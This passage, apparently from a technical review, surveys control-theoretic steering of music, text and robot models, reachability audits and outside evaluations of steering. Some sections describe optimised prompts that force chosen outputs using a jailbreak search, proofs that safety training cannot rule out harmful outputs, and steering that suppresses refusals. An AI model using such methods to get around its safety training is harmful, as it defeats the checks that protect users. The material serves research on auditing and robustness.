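Barrier methods need a constraint's slope to determine which way to push the output, but many musical rules have no usable slope. Note density, for example, counts the notes whose volume exceeds a threshold. Making a silent note slightly louder usually leaves the count unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

Huang (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Reliability of Inference Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, uses stochastic optimal control to get around this. Denoising adds a small random nudge at each step. The ideal correction is an average of the possible nudges, weighted by how well the finished pieces that follow from them obey the rule:

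correction = average of (e^(−loss)·nudge) / average of e^(−loss).

If the nudge is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the finished pieces would have losses of 0 and 2 respectively, the weights are 1 and 0.135, so the correction is (1 − 0.135)/(1 + 0.135) = 0.76. Computing this exactly would require finishing many pieces at every step. Huang's algorithm instead draws a few possible next steps, usually 16, estimates the clean piece each would lead to, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It only needs to evaluate the rule, so the rule can be any computer program.

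Huang tested the algorithm on piano music, using 200 target values for each rule. The average error in note density fell from 2.486 without guidance to 0.131, and the error in chord progression fell from 0.831 to 0.273. A gradient-based method did slightly better on the distribution of pitches, a rule that, unlike the other two, is differentiable.

The next table shows how far the overlap score fell as control of note density increased. The score compares seven attributes of the generated music, such as pitch range, with those of real music. Two sets of real pieces from the same collection score 0.945 against each other, and Huang's model scores 0.934 when no rule applies.

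| Method | Density error | Overlap score | Seconds for four excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | 0.698 | 0.914 | 48 |
| Best of 4 candidates | 0.318 | 0.895 | 278 |
| Best of 16 candidates | 0.131 | 0.880 | 1,243 |
| Guidance and best of 4 | 0.151 | 0.906 | 302 |

Using more candidates made the music follow the rule more closely but resemble real music less. Combining the two methods was a better compromise, with nearly the lowest error in a quarter of the computing time. The overlap score is only a rough measure of quality, so Huang also asked experienced listeners to rate 12 excerpts of about ten seconds each. The listeners preferred the new method to both rivals for following the rules, creativity, coherence and overall quality, though the sample was small.

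When the music had to follow all three rules at once, the algorithm alone did worse on each. The density error rose to 0.466, because a candidate that suits one rule may break another. Adding classifier guidance reduced it to 0.148.

The method does not pass the three-part test, and Huang does not present it as a guarantee. Huang states in the thesis that current guidance methods cannot ensure that the output strictly meets a requirement, and that resampling at each step until it does would take too much computing power.

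### A text generator designed as a controller

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply similar mathematics to text. They treat language generation as an optimal control problem and build a model, Manta-LM, whose generation rule approximates the solution, rather than adding a controller to a finished model. The exact solution would satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation that RE-Control uses. That equation is too hard to solve directly for text, so they use flow matching, a method related to diffusion that trains a network to predict the velocity that carries a noisy sample to a clean one. The model works on a latent representation, a list of numbers that encodes the text, and its policy acts as a closed-loop controller because each move depends on the current state.

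One way to test such a controller is to measure how far the finished representation is from a target. A small distance would show that the controller tracks its target, but not how often the text is accurate or acceptable, because two sentences with nearby representations can differ in a name or a "not". An approximately optimal rule also does not by itself guarantee anything over a set of disturbances.

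### Steering a robot through its hidden states

A vision-language-action model receives camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's position, and outputs movements. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) control such models with a linear probe and the smallest correction that brings the probe's output into a chosen range, as LiSeCo does for text.

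Their probe reads the average of the hidden states over all tokens, and the controller adds the same correction to every token's hidden state. This shifts the average by a given amount with the smallest total squared change. With two tokens, for example, raising the average by 1 takes a total squared change of 1² + 1² = 2 if both rise by 1, but 2² = 4 if only one rises by 2.

Probes on the hidden states of four models explained 81 to 100 per cent of the variation in a robot's position. They were clearly worse at predicting its next movement, particularly on data from real robots. The controller still puts every probe reading inside the band by construction, so the experiments could measure what the robot did as a result.

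Buurmeijer and colleagues used the model π0.5 without retraining it. In simulation, they required the robot to lift objects by at most 10 centimetres or by at least 20, with 100 runs per method. The controller greatly increased the share of runs that met the limit and kept task success high. Drawing up to 100 possible movements and choosing the best met each limit in fewer than 10 per cent of runs. But clipping the commanded movement, which acts directly on the output, also worked well. For the 20-centimetre minimum, it needed only a 4-centimetre safety margin so that the robot began to rise early enough.

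Clipping does not help with constraints on how the robot grasps an object or which object it picks up. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice. Value vectors are an earlier steering method that overwrites selected activations.

| Preferred choice | Setting and runs | No control (%) | Prompt (%) | Value vectors (%) | Controller (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base | Simulation, 100 | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
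| Mug by its handle | Hardware, 50 | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Banana, not fork, for a blender | Hardware, 50 | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Glass, not plastic, for an oven | Hardware, 50 | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

Robust control had large effects on real outputs and added only about 1 per cent to computing time. The robot picked up an object in every hardware run, but the researchers did not test whether it could finish the blender and oven tasks.

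The mug result shows that a guarantee about the probe reading does not guarantee the robot's behaviour. The reading stayed in its band throughout, yet in 26 per cent of runs the robot took the mug by the rim, with a finger in the coffee. Even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. The researchers also fitted the probes on 50 uncontrolled runs of the same tasks, so the results may not carry over to a new kitchen. The method passes the three-part test only for the probe reading, and Buurmeijer and colleagues say that it does not guarantee safety. They suggest combining it with a filter on the robot's actions.

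### Robots under changed conditions

*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) is about keeping robots working when their surroundings change. A world action model predicts both what the cameras will see next and what the robot should do. It can fail if someone turns a camera, moves the gripper's starting position or adds noise to the images.

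For each of these changes, the researchers recorded hidden states under normal and altered conditions and used the difference as a steering direction. Their controller, WA-LQR, works much like Activation-LQR but saves computing power by calculating the correction in a space with far fewer dimensions than the full hidden state. It solves a separate control problem for each denoising step, and the steering weakens as the robot proceeds.

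All the tests ran in simulation, on tasks such as putting two objects in a basket. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | Change | No steering (%) | Fixed vector (%) | WA-LQR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera angle | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper position | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper position | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
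| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA | Camera angle | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper position | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

Each Cosmos-Policy figure covers five tasks with 30 trials each and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gains of 11 to 13 points for the camera and the gripper are probably real but imprecise. On image noise, the fixed vector did better than feedback, with an average gain of 40.6 points compared with 32.0 for WA-LQR. Hong and colleagues suggest that noisy and clean images produce such distinct hidden states in this model that a constant correction is enough, though they also found that the fixed vector is very sensitive to its strength. Their headline improvement of "up to 41%" matches the fixed vector's average gain on noise, not WA-LQR's.

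LingBot-VA hardly benefited from feedback steering, but feedback avoided most of the harm that the fixed vector caused. This fits the idea that a controller should do less when the reading is already close to its setpoint. The researchers had predicted the weak result because normal and altered conditions were hard to tell apart in the model's hidden states. An engineer could use the same check to decide whether steering is worth trying before running a robot.

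The gains may be smaller in ordinary use. For Cosmos-Policy, the researchers grouped tasks that appeared to share a steering direction, and they know of no simple way to predict which tasks will share one. Each direction also corrects only one kind of change, so an operator would have to know whether the camera had moved or the image had become noisy. WA-LQR has no proof covering a range of camera angles or noise levels, so it fails the three-part test.

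## Sampling audits of which outputs a controller can reach

A controller may fail because it is badly designed or because no permitted intervention would have worked. A thermostat connected only to a heater can warm a room from 15 degrees to 20, but on a hot day no thermostat could make the heater cool it from 25 degrees to 20.

Control engineers call an output reachable from a given starting state if some permitted sequence of inputs produces it. The outputs reachable from one starting state form its reachable set. A system is controllable over a range of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting state. (The backward reachable tube that Karnik and Bansal used is different, because it contains starting states that lead to a failure.)

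Nobody can calculate the reachable set of a large generative model from its equations. Researchers instead try many inputs and record what comes out.

### Short prompts that force the next word

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether placing up to ten tokens in front of a Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens could make a language model continue it with a chosen token. The model always picked the most probable next token. A program searched for prompts that worked, using an algorithm developed for jailbreaks to find the longer prompts.

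On all three models tested, the search could force the token that actually came next in Wikipedia at least 97 per cent of the time, and tokens among the model's own 75 most probable choices at least 85 per cent of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the whole probability ranking, it succeeded 46 per cent of the time on Falcon-7B. Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

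These figures are lower bounds, since the search may have missed prompts that work. To show that an output is out of reach, Bhargava and colleagues proved a bound for a single self-attention layer, the part of the model that mixes information between tokens. Let d be the length of the part of the layer's output, for the text alone, that lies at right angles to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel this part. The desired output is unreachable with k prompt tokens if

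d > k·γ, where γ = σ·M·e^α / g.

Here M is the maximum length of a prompt token's vector, and σ is the most the layer can magnify it. The factor e^α is the largest attention weight a prompt token could receive before normalisation, and g is the sum of the unnormalised weights over the text's own tokens. If d is 3 and γ is 0.5, no prompt of five tokens or fewer can work, but a prompt of six might.

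The bound is probably loose because it multiplies several worst cases. For instance, e^α is about 22,000 when α = 10. The bound also covers only one layer of a model, and the experiments cover only one token of a reply.

### Reachable by which kind of intervention?

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that many common architectures can produce any output from some input, for almost every choice of weights. A typical block in these networks computes

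output = x + f(normalised x).

Normalisation keeps the correction f within limits. Suppose the input x is a single number, the output is x + f(x), f always lies between −3 and 3, and the target is 10. An input of 7 gives at most 10, and an input of 13 gives at least 10. Because the output changes continuously with the input, some input from 7 to 13 gives exactly 10. Results from topology extend the argument to many dimensions.

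Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, in theory, safety training cannot stop such models from producing harmful outputs. They acknowledge that finding the necessary input may be computationally infeasible. Their argument also treats inputs as vectors of real numbers, whereas a user can enter only tokens, each with its own fixed vector.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) shows that the hidden states prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector almost surely moves the model to a state between these points, which no prompt can reproduce. The researchers tested three models and found no prompt that matched a steered state.

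Mishra and colleagues' theorem rules out any prompt that reproduces the steered hidden states exactly. They infer that no prompt produces the steered behaviour, but this does not follow, because different hidden states can lead to the same words. They are right to conclude, more narrowly, that success with steering does not show that a user could get the same result by prompting. An audit therefore has to specify which interventions it permits.

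### A dialogue as a control loop

The most developed audit method is *GenCtrl*, a toolkit that Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues released in January 2026. It estimates which outputs a given kind of intervention can reach, without using the model's weights or hidden states. Unlike LiSeCo, which Cheng and Amo Alonso developed earlier, GenCtrl does not correct anything.

The experiments apply feedback on the interaction axis, where the control input is the user's next message. A readout function turns the model's reply into a number or category. In the main task, the user requests a story at a given level of formality, from 0 to 100 per cent, and a separate neural network scores the reply. If the score misses the target, the next message contains the requested and measured values and a request to try again.

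The program estimates the reachable set from one starting context by drawing requests at random, running a conversation for each and recording the final scores. Each run is called a rollout. A continuous scale contains infinitely many values, so the program divides it into cells. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formality scale has ten cells.

### How many samples are enough

The first formula gives the number of rollouts. The method ignores any cell whose probability is below a chosen precision p. A more probable cell escapes m independent rollouts with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m. With N cells, the chance of missing at least one is at most N times as large. Keeping this chance below δ requires

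m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

With 10 cells and both p and δ at 0.05, the second term is log(0.005)/log(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 rollouts suffice. Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution. In 200 repetitions, about 40 rollouts were already enough for 95 per cent reliability.

The second formula gives the number of starting contexts. Full controllability would require a cell to be reachable from every possible context, so the definition tolerates failure in a fraction α of them. The program keeps only the cells that it reached from all k sampled contexts. A cell reachable from fewer than 1 − α of contexts should survive this test with a probability below (1 − α)^k. The formula is

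k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α),

where ε limits a measure of wrongly included cells and δ_C is the chance of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and ε·δ_C = 0.005, the result is 50.3, so 51 contexts suffice.

The two numbers cannot simply be combined, because all the reachable sets must be complete. If each of 51 sets has a 95 per cent chance of being complete, the guaranteed probability that all of them are complete is only 0.95^51, or about 7 per cent. The toolkit automatically chooses stricter settings. For 95 per cent overall confidence with ε = 0.05, the formulas require about 200 rollouts from each of 62 contexts, or roughly 12,500 conversations.

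### Errors in the controllable set

Cheng and colleagues state that their estimate never leaves out a cell that belongs in the controllable set. This is wrong for the definition with a tolerance. A cell reachable from 95 per cent of contexts meets the 90 per cent requirement, but the chance that all 51 sampled contexts can reach it is 7 per cent, so the program would usually discard it.

The program can also make the opposite error and wrongly include a cell. The proof assumes that each estimated reachable set contains only cells with a probability of at least p, but the rollouts also find rarer ones. Suppose a cell has a probability of 6 per cent from half of all contexts and 4 per cent from the other half. With p at 5 per cent, it counts as reachable from only half of them. But 200 rollouts will almost always find it from either kind of context, so the program will include it. The guarantee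 against wrong inclusions still holds if "reachable" means reachable with any probability at all, which is a weaker property.

### Formality in small language models

The formality tests used SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have 3 to 4 billion weights. A fourth model wrote the conversation openings that served as starting contexts. Without examples in the request, none of the three was fully controllable within five turns, and all tended to write too formally. When the first message included five sample texts with their formality levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

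The replies often overshot the target, and feedback between turns did not make them converge steadily. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen3-4B for 25.65 per cent formality. Its first reply scored 12.27 and its second 25.24. In another, the target was 96.31 per cent, and after the first reply the model wrote four slight variations on "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", all scoring above 99. The corrections had almost no effect, but these replies count as successes because they are within the 10-point tolerance.

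Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the larger ones could reach more of the formality scale. Without examples, however, even the largest missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with the 0.33 expected from choosing a value at random.

### Other tasks and image generators

Success on one task did not predict success on another. With five examples, Qwen3-4B was fully controllable when asked for an odd or even number, while Gemma3-4B was not. When asked for a string of 1 to 10 characters, Gemma3-4B did best but reached only 80 per cent of the lengths. When asked for a sentence with a given average word length, from 2 to 10 letters, Gemma3-4B reached 61 per cent of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18 per cent and Qwen3-4B 7 per cent.

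The word-length figures are less reliable than the others. A tolerance of 0.1 divides the word-length range into 80 cells, and at most 20 of them can have a probability of 5 per cent or more. The first formula therefore guarantees nothing about most of the range, even for a model that follows every request perfectly.

Image generators also did poorly on simple requests. When prompts specified 0 to 20 objects on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.5 objects, though it generally drew more when the prompt specified more. Models often put objects in the centre when the prompt specified a corner.

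The method does not test whether a model produces the output a user requests, and the results for colour saturation show this most clearly. FLUX-s and SDXL produced images across the whole range of saturation, so their coverage was complete, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues call these models "theoretically controllable" in one place and describe saturation as not controllable in another. The first description fits the formal definition, but a user who wanted a pale image could not reliably get one by asking for it.

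### Reaching an output once and producing it reliably

The formal definition requires only that some input lead to each output. A model that ignored every request and produced each of ten formality levels equally often would almost certainly produce all ten in 104 rollouts. It would then count as fully controllable, even though it gave users the level they asked for only a tenth of the time. Cheng and colleagues therefore report the correlation and average error separately, but the sample-size guarantees do not cover these figures.

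If the model and its starting context are fixed and nothing is random, an operator can record a prompt that worked and reuse it to get the same result. With random sampling, the same prompt may give a different result. A method that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but the operator still needs a reliable way to recognise a success.

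Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this gap in a rewriting task. They scored texts for reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, and asked models to change up to three of these at once. They separated errors along the requested direction from side effects, meaning changes in other directions.

Suppose a text starts at (0.5, 0.5) on scales for formality and length, and the user wants (0.8, 0.5). The model returns (0.7, 0.7). Formality has risen by 0.2 instead of 0.3, so the model has missed a third of the requested change. Length has also risen by 0.2, though the user wanted it unchanged. Dividing this unrequested change by the total distance moved, 0.28, gives a side-effect score of 0.71.

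Among the Llama models, the one with 70 billion weights had the best median side-effect score, 0.72, which is about as bad as in this example. Larger models were better at changing the requested attributes by the right amount, but side effects remained common. Generating many candidates and keeping the one closest to the target reduced the total error substantially. The models could therefore produce better rewrites than a single attempt usually gave, but finding them required repeated generation and a scorer.

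### Certificates as a tool for regulators

Amo Alonso and Pavone propose that regulators or standards bodies could use certificates of this kind. They argue that such a certificate, unlike a benchmark score, "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution". GenCtrl, by Cheng and colleagues including Amo Alonso, does not support that claim. It states that its guarantees do not transfer to a new distribution of inputs or starting contexts, or to a new readout. Amo Alonso and Pavone's own formula for controllability also includes a distribution of contexts.

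The confusion may come from the term "distribution-free", which in statistics means that a sample-size formula works whatever distribution the samples come from. The conclusion still applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled, so an audit based on polite conversation openings provides no guarantee for angry users.

When requests included no examples, Gemma3-4B did not reach part of the formality scale. Amo Alonso and Pavone call that part "provably-not-reachable" and say that no permitted sequence of interventions could take the model there. However, the audit drew all its requests from one template and all its feedback from another, and the same model reached the whole scale when the request included five examples. The result without examples shows at most that, from at least one of the sampled contexts, random requests in that format rarely or never produce certain scores.

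The limits are more serious for harmful outputs. If a model produces a harmful output in one conversation in 1,000, an audit with 104 rollouts will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. In an example about toxicity, Cheng and colleagues lower p to 0.001 and give a minimum of 2,204 samples, but their formula requires 5,073. Even a much larger sample would be unlikely to contain an attacker's prompt. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens, so random sampling would almost never find the prompts that Bhargava and colleagues found through optimisation.

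GenCtrl's guarantee is statistical and allows failures in some contexts, so it does not provide robust control in the strict sense. Regulators could still use it to compare two ways of correcting a model under the same conditions. They would need to choose the contexts, inputs and readout themselves, since a developer could otherwise pick favourable ones.

For a safety requirement, a direct estimate of the failure rate would be more useful than a map of reachable outputs. If about 3,000 independent conversations contain no failure, an auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 for conversations drawn in the same way. This estimate also depends on the chosen distribution and on a readout that recognises failures, but unlike GenCtrl's coverage figure, it measures how often the model breaks the requirement.

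## Outside tests and the record of deployed systems

Most of the results so far come from the inventors of the method being tested, who chose the benchmark and may have tuned their own method more carefully than the alternatives. Since 2024, other researchers have run larger comparisons, mainly of fixed steering vectors. None of those below includes LiSeCo, PID Steering or Activation-LQR, but they are still relevant to feedback controllers, which often use the same kinds of directions and probes.

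### Steering that works on average

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested whether a vector has the same effect on every input. They used two models with 7 and 14 billion weights and 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy. One answer to each question showed the behaviour and the other did not. They measured the model's preference from its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities:

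preference = logit(desired answer) − logit(other answer).

They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it pushes the model towards the other answer.

Suppose the slope is 3 for half the questions and −1 for the rest. The average is 1, so the vector appears to work, although it has the wrong effect on half the questions. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the inputs. Some of the variation came from the answer labels. In some datasets a model was easier to steer when the desired answer was labelled A, and in others when it was labelled B, even though the researchers had randomised the labels before building the vectors.

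Tan and colleagues also built vectors under one prompt and applied them under another, such as a prompt telling the model to suppress the behaviour. Most vectors still worked, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient for operators, who usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model does not show without it.

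*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two signs that a steering vector will work: the differences between individual pairs of examples point in roughly the same direction as the vector, and the hidden states for the two behaviours form clearly separate groups. Hong and colleagues used a similar check to predict where feedback steering would be of little help to robots.

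In ordinary use, an operator sets the strength once, and the model then receives many kinds of prompts. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this situation with four types of fixed vector, choosing each strength on separate data and keeping it the same when they changed the prompts. On a task about avoiding hallucination, one vector raised the score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.59 to 0.78. Adding a role-playing instruction lowered the score to 0.67, removing more than half of the gain. On Gemma-7B, the same change lowered the score only from 0.80 to 0.75. These were multiple-choice questions too, so the results may not apply to free text.

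A feedback controller could respond to a changed prompt by correcting more strongly. But its probe and setpoint also come from earlier data, and the tests on fixed vectors cannot show how well they would work on changed prompts.

### Prompting as the baseline

A simpler way to change a model's output is to ask for the change in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and with finetuning, which is further training on examples. Each method had to make a model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies to ordinary instructions. The comparison used 500 concepts and two Gemma models, one with 2 billion weights and one with 9 billion.

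A language model judged each reply from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it expressed the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency).

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and one with a zero on any point gets zero. A method therefore cannot score well by repeating the concept endlessly.

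Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected a concept in existing text. The detection figure in the table is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2 billion weights | Steering, 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (finetuning) | not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |
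| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of two means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting had the best average score. It improved greatly on the larger model, while the steering methods did not. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1 themselves, so they had no obvious reason to favour prompting. The sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many separate features, may deserve a higher score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to help choose and label its features, and came close to a common finetuning method on the same benchmark.

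The linear probe's result is the most relevant to feedback control. The probe was among the best detectors, but adding its direction to the hidden state hardly produced the concept. LiSeCo corrects hidden states along a probe's direction, so this is a reason to check the model's output as well as the probe's readings. The result does not test LiSeCo directly, because Wu and colleagues added a constant amount to introduce a concept, whereas LiSeCo keeps a reading within a limit.

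### Unfamiliar languages

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of comparison to 23 methods with a test suite called SteerScope. It used the same two Gemma models and measured several side effects, including those on general knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. The overall figure is an equally weighted average of eleven losses, so a user who cares mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently.

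Some methods respond to the current hidden state. PSR uses a learned gate that changes the steering strength from token to token, and HyperSteer uses a second network to build a new vector from the model's activations. Neither has a setpoint, but both are closer to feedback than steering with a fixed vector is.

The next table compares the smaller model's results with instructions in English, the language of the main tests, and in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. Each pair gives the English figure first. Gains and losses are on the 0 to 2 scale, relative to the unsteered model in the same language. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the overall score remained in the other languages.

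| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Improvement kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 92 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 82 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 | 57 |
| Difference of two means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 46 |

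The fixed vector expressed the concept equally strongly in the other languages but damaged relevance and fluency more than twice as much. A test that measured only the concept would not have shown this. PSR did much better, but HyperSteer did not, so a method that responds to the hidden state is not necessarily reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

ODESteer, which uses a learned barrier function, is not in the published version of this table. Yang and colleagues left out methods that improved the English score by less than 0.1. ODESteer had done well on TruthfulQA in Skifstad and colleagues' tests, so success at one steering task may be a poor predictor of success at another.

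Prompting has an advantage in these comparisons because a model trained to follow instructions will readily mention a bridge when asked. That advantage may not extend to preventing harmful output, since an attacker may get the model to ignore its instructions. A safety reminder in the prompt may also cause needless refusals, as it did in Tran and colleagues' tests. A developer can combine prompting with steering, as Kong and colleagues did.

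### Side effects on safety and accuracy

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, studied what else changes when steering targets a safety property. They applied five methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion weights, aiming to reduce bias, hallucination or refusal, and tested the models on 18 datasets. Their measure of side effects is

√(average of (score after − score before)²),

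taken over the datasets that the steering did not target. Squaring stops opposite changes from cancelling out. If one score rises by 0.1, another falls by 0.1 and a third stays the same, the average change is zero but this measure gives 0.08.

All five methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, worsened by up to 76 per cent. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers by up to 25 per cent to the right or 28 per cent to the left, depending on the model. Steering that suppressed refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26 per cent.

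Side effects may also be asymmetric. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which covers 67 behaviours in three models, reports cases where steering towards one behaviour strengthens a second, but steering towards the second weakens the first. The researchers could often forecast these effects before steering, which would help an operator decide what to test. A controller that keeps one reading in a band does not measure the other 66 behaviours unless someone adds a probe for each.

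Steering can also make larger models less accurate. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested an automatic method for steering individual features on two Llama models. The method changed the target behaviour but lowered accuracy from 87 to 73 per cent on the model with 70 billion weights, and from 66 to 46 per cent on the one with 8 billion. Coherence also fell on both models. Prompting changed the behaviour only modestly but left accuracy intact. These results cover a single steering method, benchmark and model family. Skifstad and colleagues saw little change in perplexity when they steered a 70-billion-weight model with feedback, but perplexity does not measure whether answers are correct.

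These studies provide little evidence about long outputs. Wu and colleagues stopped each reply at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, though they describe their test as covering long-form text. A small error that builds up over several pages or a long conversation would not show up in such a test.

### When the controller and the evaluator share a blind spot

An automatic evaluator can exaggerate an improvement if it makes the same mistakes as the controller's sensor. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 replies are hostile. Sixty contain swear words and 40 are insults in polite language. The controller's probe and the evaluator's classifier were trained on similar comments, and both detect only the swear words.

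The controller reduces the number of replies with swear words from 60 to 6. Of the 54 replies it changes, 34 become harmless and 20 become politely worded insults. By the classifier's count, hostility has fallen tenfold. A human reader would also count the polite insults, which rise from 40 to 60, so the total number of hostile replies falls by only about a third, from 100 to 66.

Evaluating with a separate classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the one used for steering. Karnik and Bansal's tests used one classifier for both, so the two roles shared every mistake. Even if the controller and evaluator have nothing in common at the start, researchers who try many steering strengths and keep the one with the best evaluation score are fitting the controller to the evaluator.

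Using language models as judges raises a similar concern. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that in steering research a single advanced model often both generates the outputs and evaluates them. For SteerScope, Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by using one model to write the training examples and another to judge the replies.

Even without overlap, the choice of evaluator can change a result. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a language model classified 46.3 per cent of 28,400 replies to harmless requests as refusals. A program that searched the same replies for phrases such as "I cannot help" classified 34.4 per cent as refusals. This 12-point difference is larger than many improvements that steering papers report.

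### What human readers noticed

The best way to check an automatic score is to ask people to read the text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights towards six emotions, using fixed vectors at eight strengths from zero to 0.35. They collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. The readers rated each text from 0 to 7 for every emotion and for how easy it was to understand. A classifier also estimated the probability of each emotion.

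People noticed the steering, and at the highest strength their average rating rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear. Their rating for surprise did not increase. The classifier's scores for disgust and fear rose close to the maximum of 1, while the average human rating never passed 5 out of 7. That gap is hard to interpret, because a classifier can give fear a high confidence score even when the text expresses it only mildly.

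The readers also noticed emotions that the classifier missed. When the researchers steered towards anger, readers also saw more disgust and sadness, but the classifier's scores for the other emotions mostly stayed level or fell. One likely reason is that the classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so a rise in one emotion pushes the others down. A researcher who relied on the classifier would conclude that steering was more precise than it seemed to readers. The classifier could also understate an effect. Its score for anger rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while the human rating rose from 0.91 to 3.10.

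Text became harder to understand at strengths above about 0.15, and automatic ratings of how easy it was to understand closely followed the human ones. Individual readers often disagreed about emotions, but averages over ten readers were fairly consistent for every emotion except surprise. The researchers belong to the group that developed the steering method, so this is independent evidence about the classifier more than about the method.

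Smaller studies also suggest that automatic judges usually get the direction right but not always the size:

- In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), 30 people rated whether steered requests read like those of real users, who tend to be brief and informal. Their average score rose from 2.23 to 3.77 out of 5, and the automatic judge's score from 1.63 to 3.39. The two agreed well on brevity but much less on informality.
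- In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), 23 people rated 296 replies and ranked five methods in the same order as the judge.
- In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), the differences between methods were smaller for human raters than for the GPT-4o judge. The raters were the paper's own authors.
- In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), people compared 320 pairs of steered and unsteered outputs without knowing which was which. Their agreement with the judge was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

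The feedback controllers in earlier sections have less evidence from human raters. Cheng and colleagues, for example, had people blindly rate how natural LiSeCo's texts were, but used a classifier to decide whether the texts were toxic.

### Guaranteeing the format

Grammar-constrained decoding is a hard constraint on text that is already in wide use. It enforces a strict format, such as a form with named fields, which developers often need when a program has to read a model's output. The developer writes the format as a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid text. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities.

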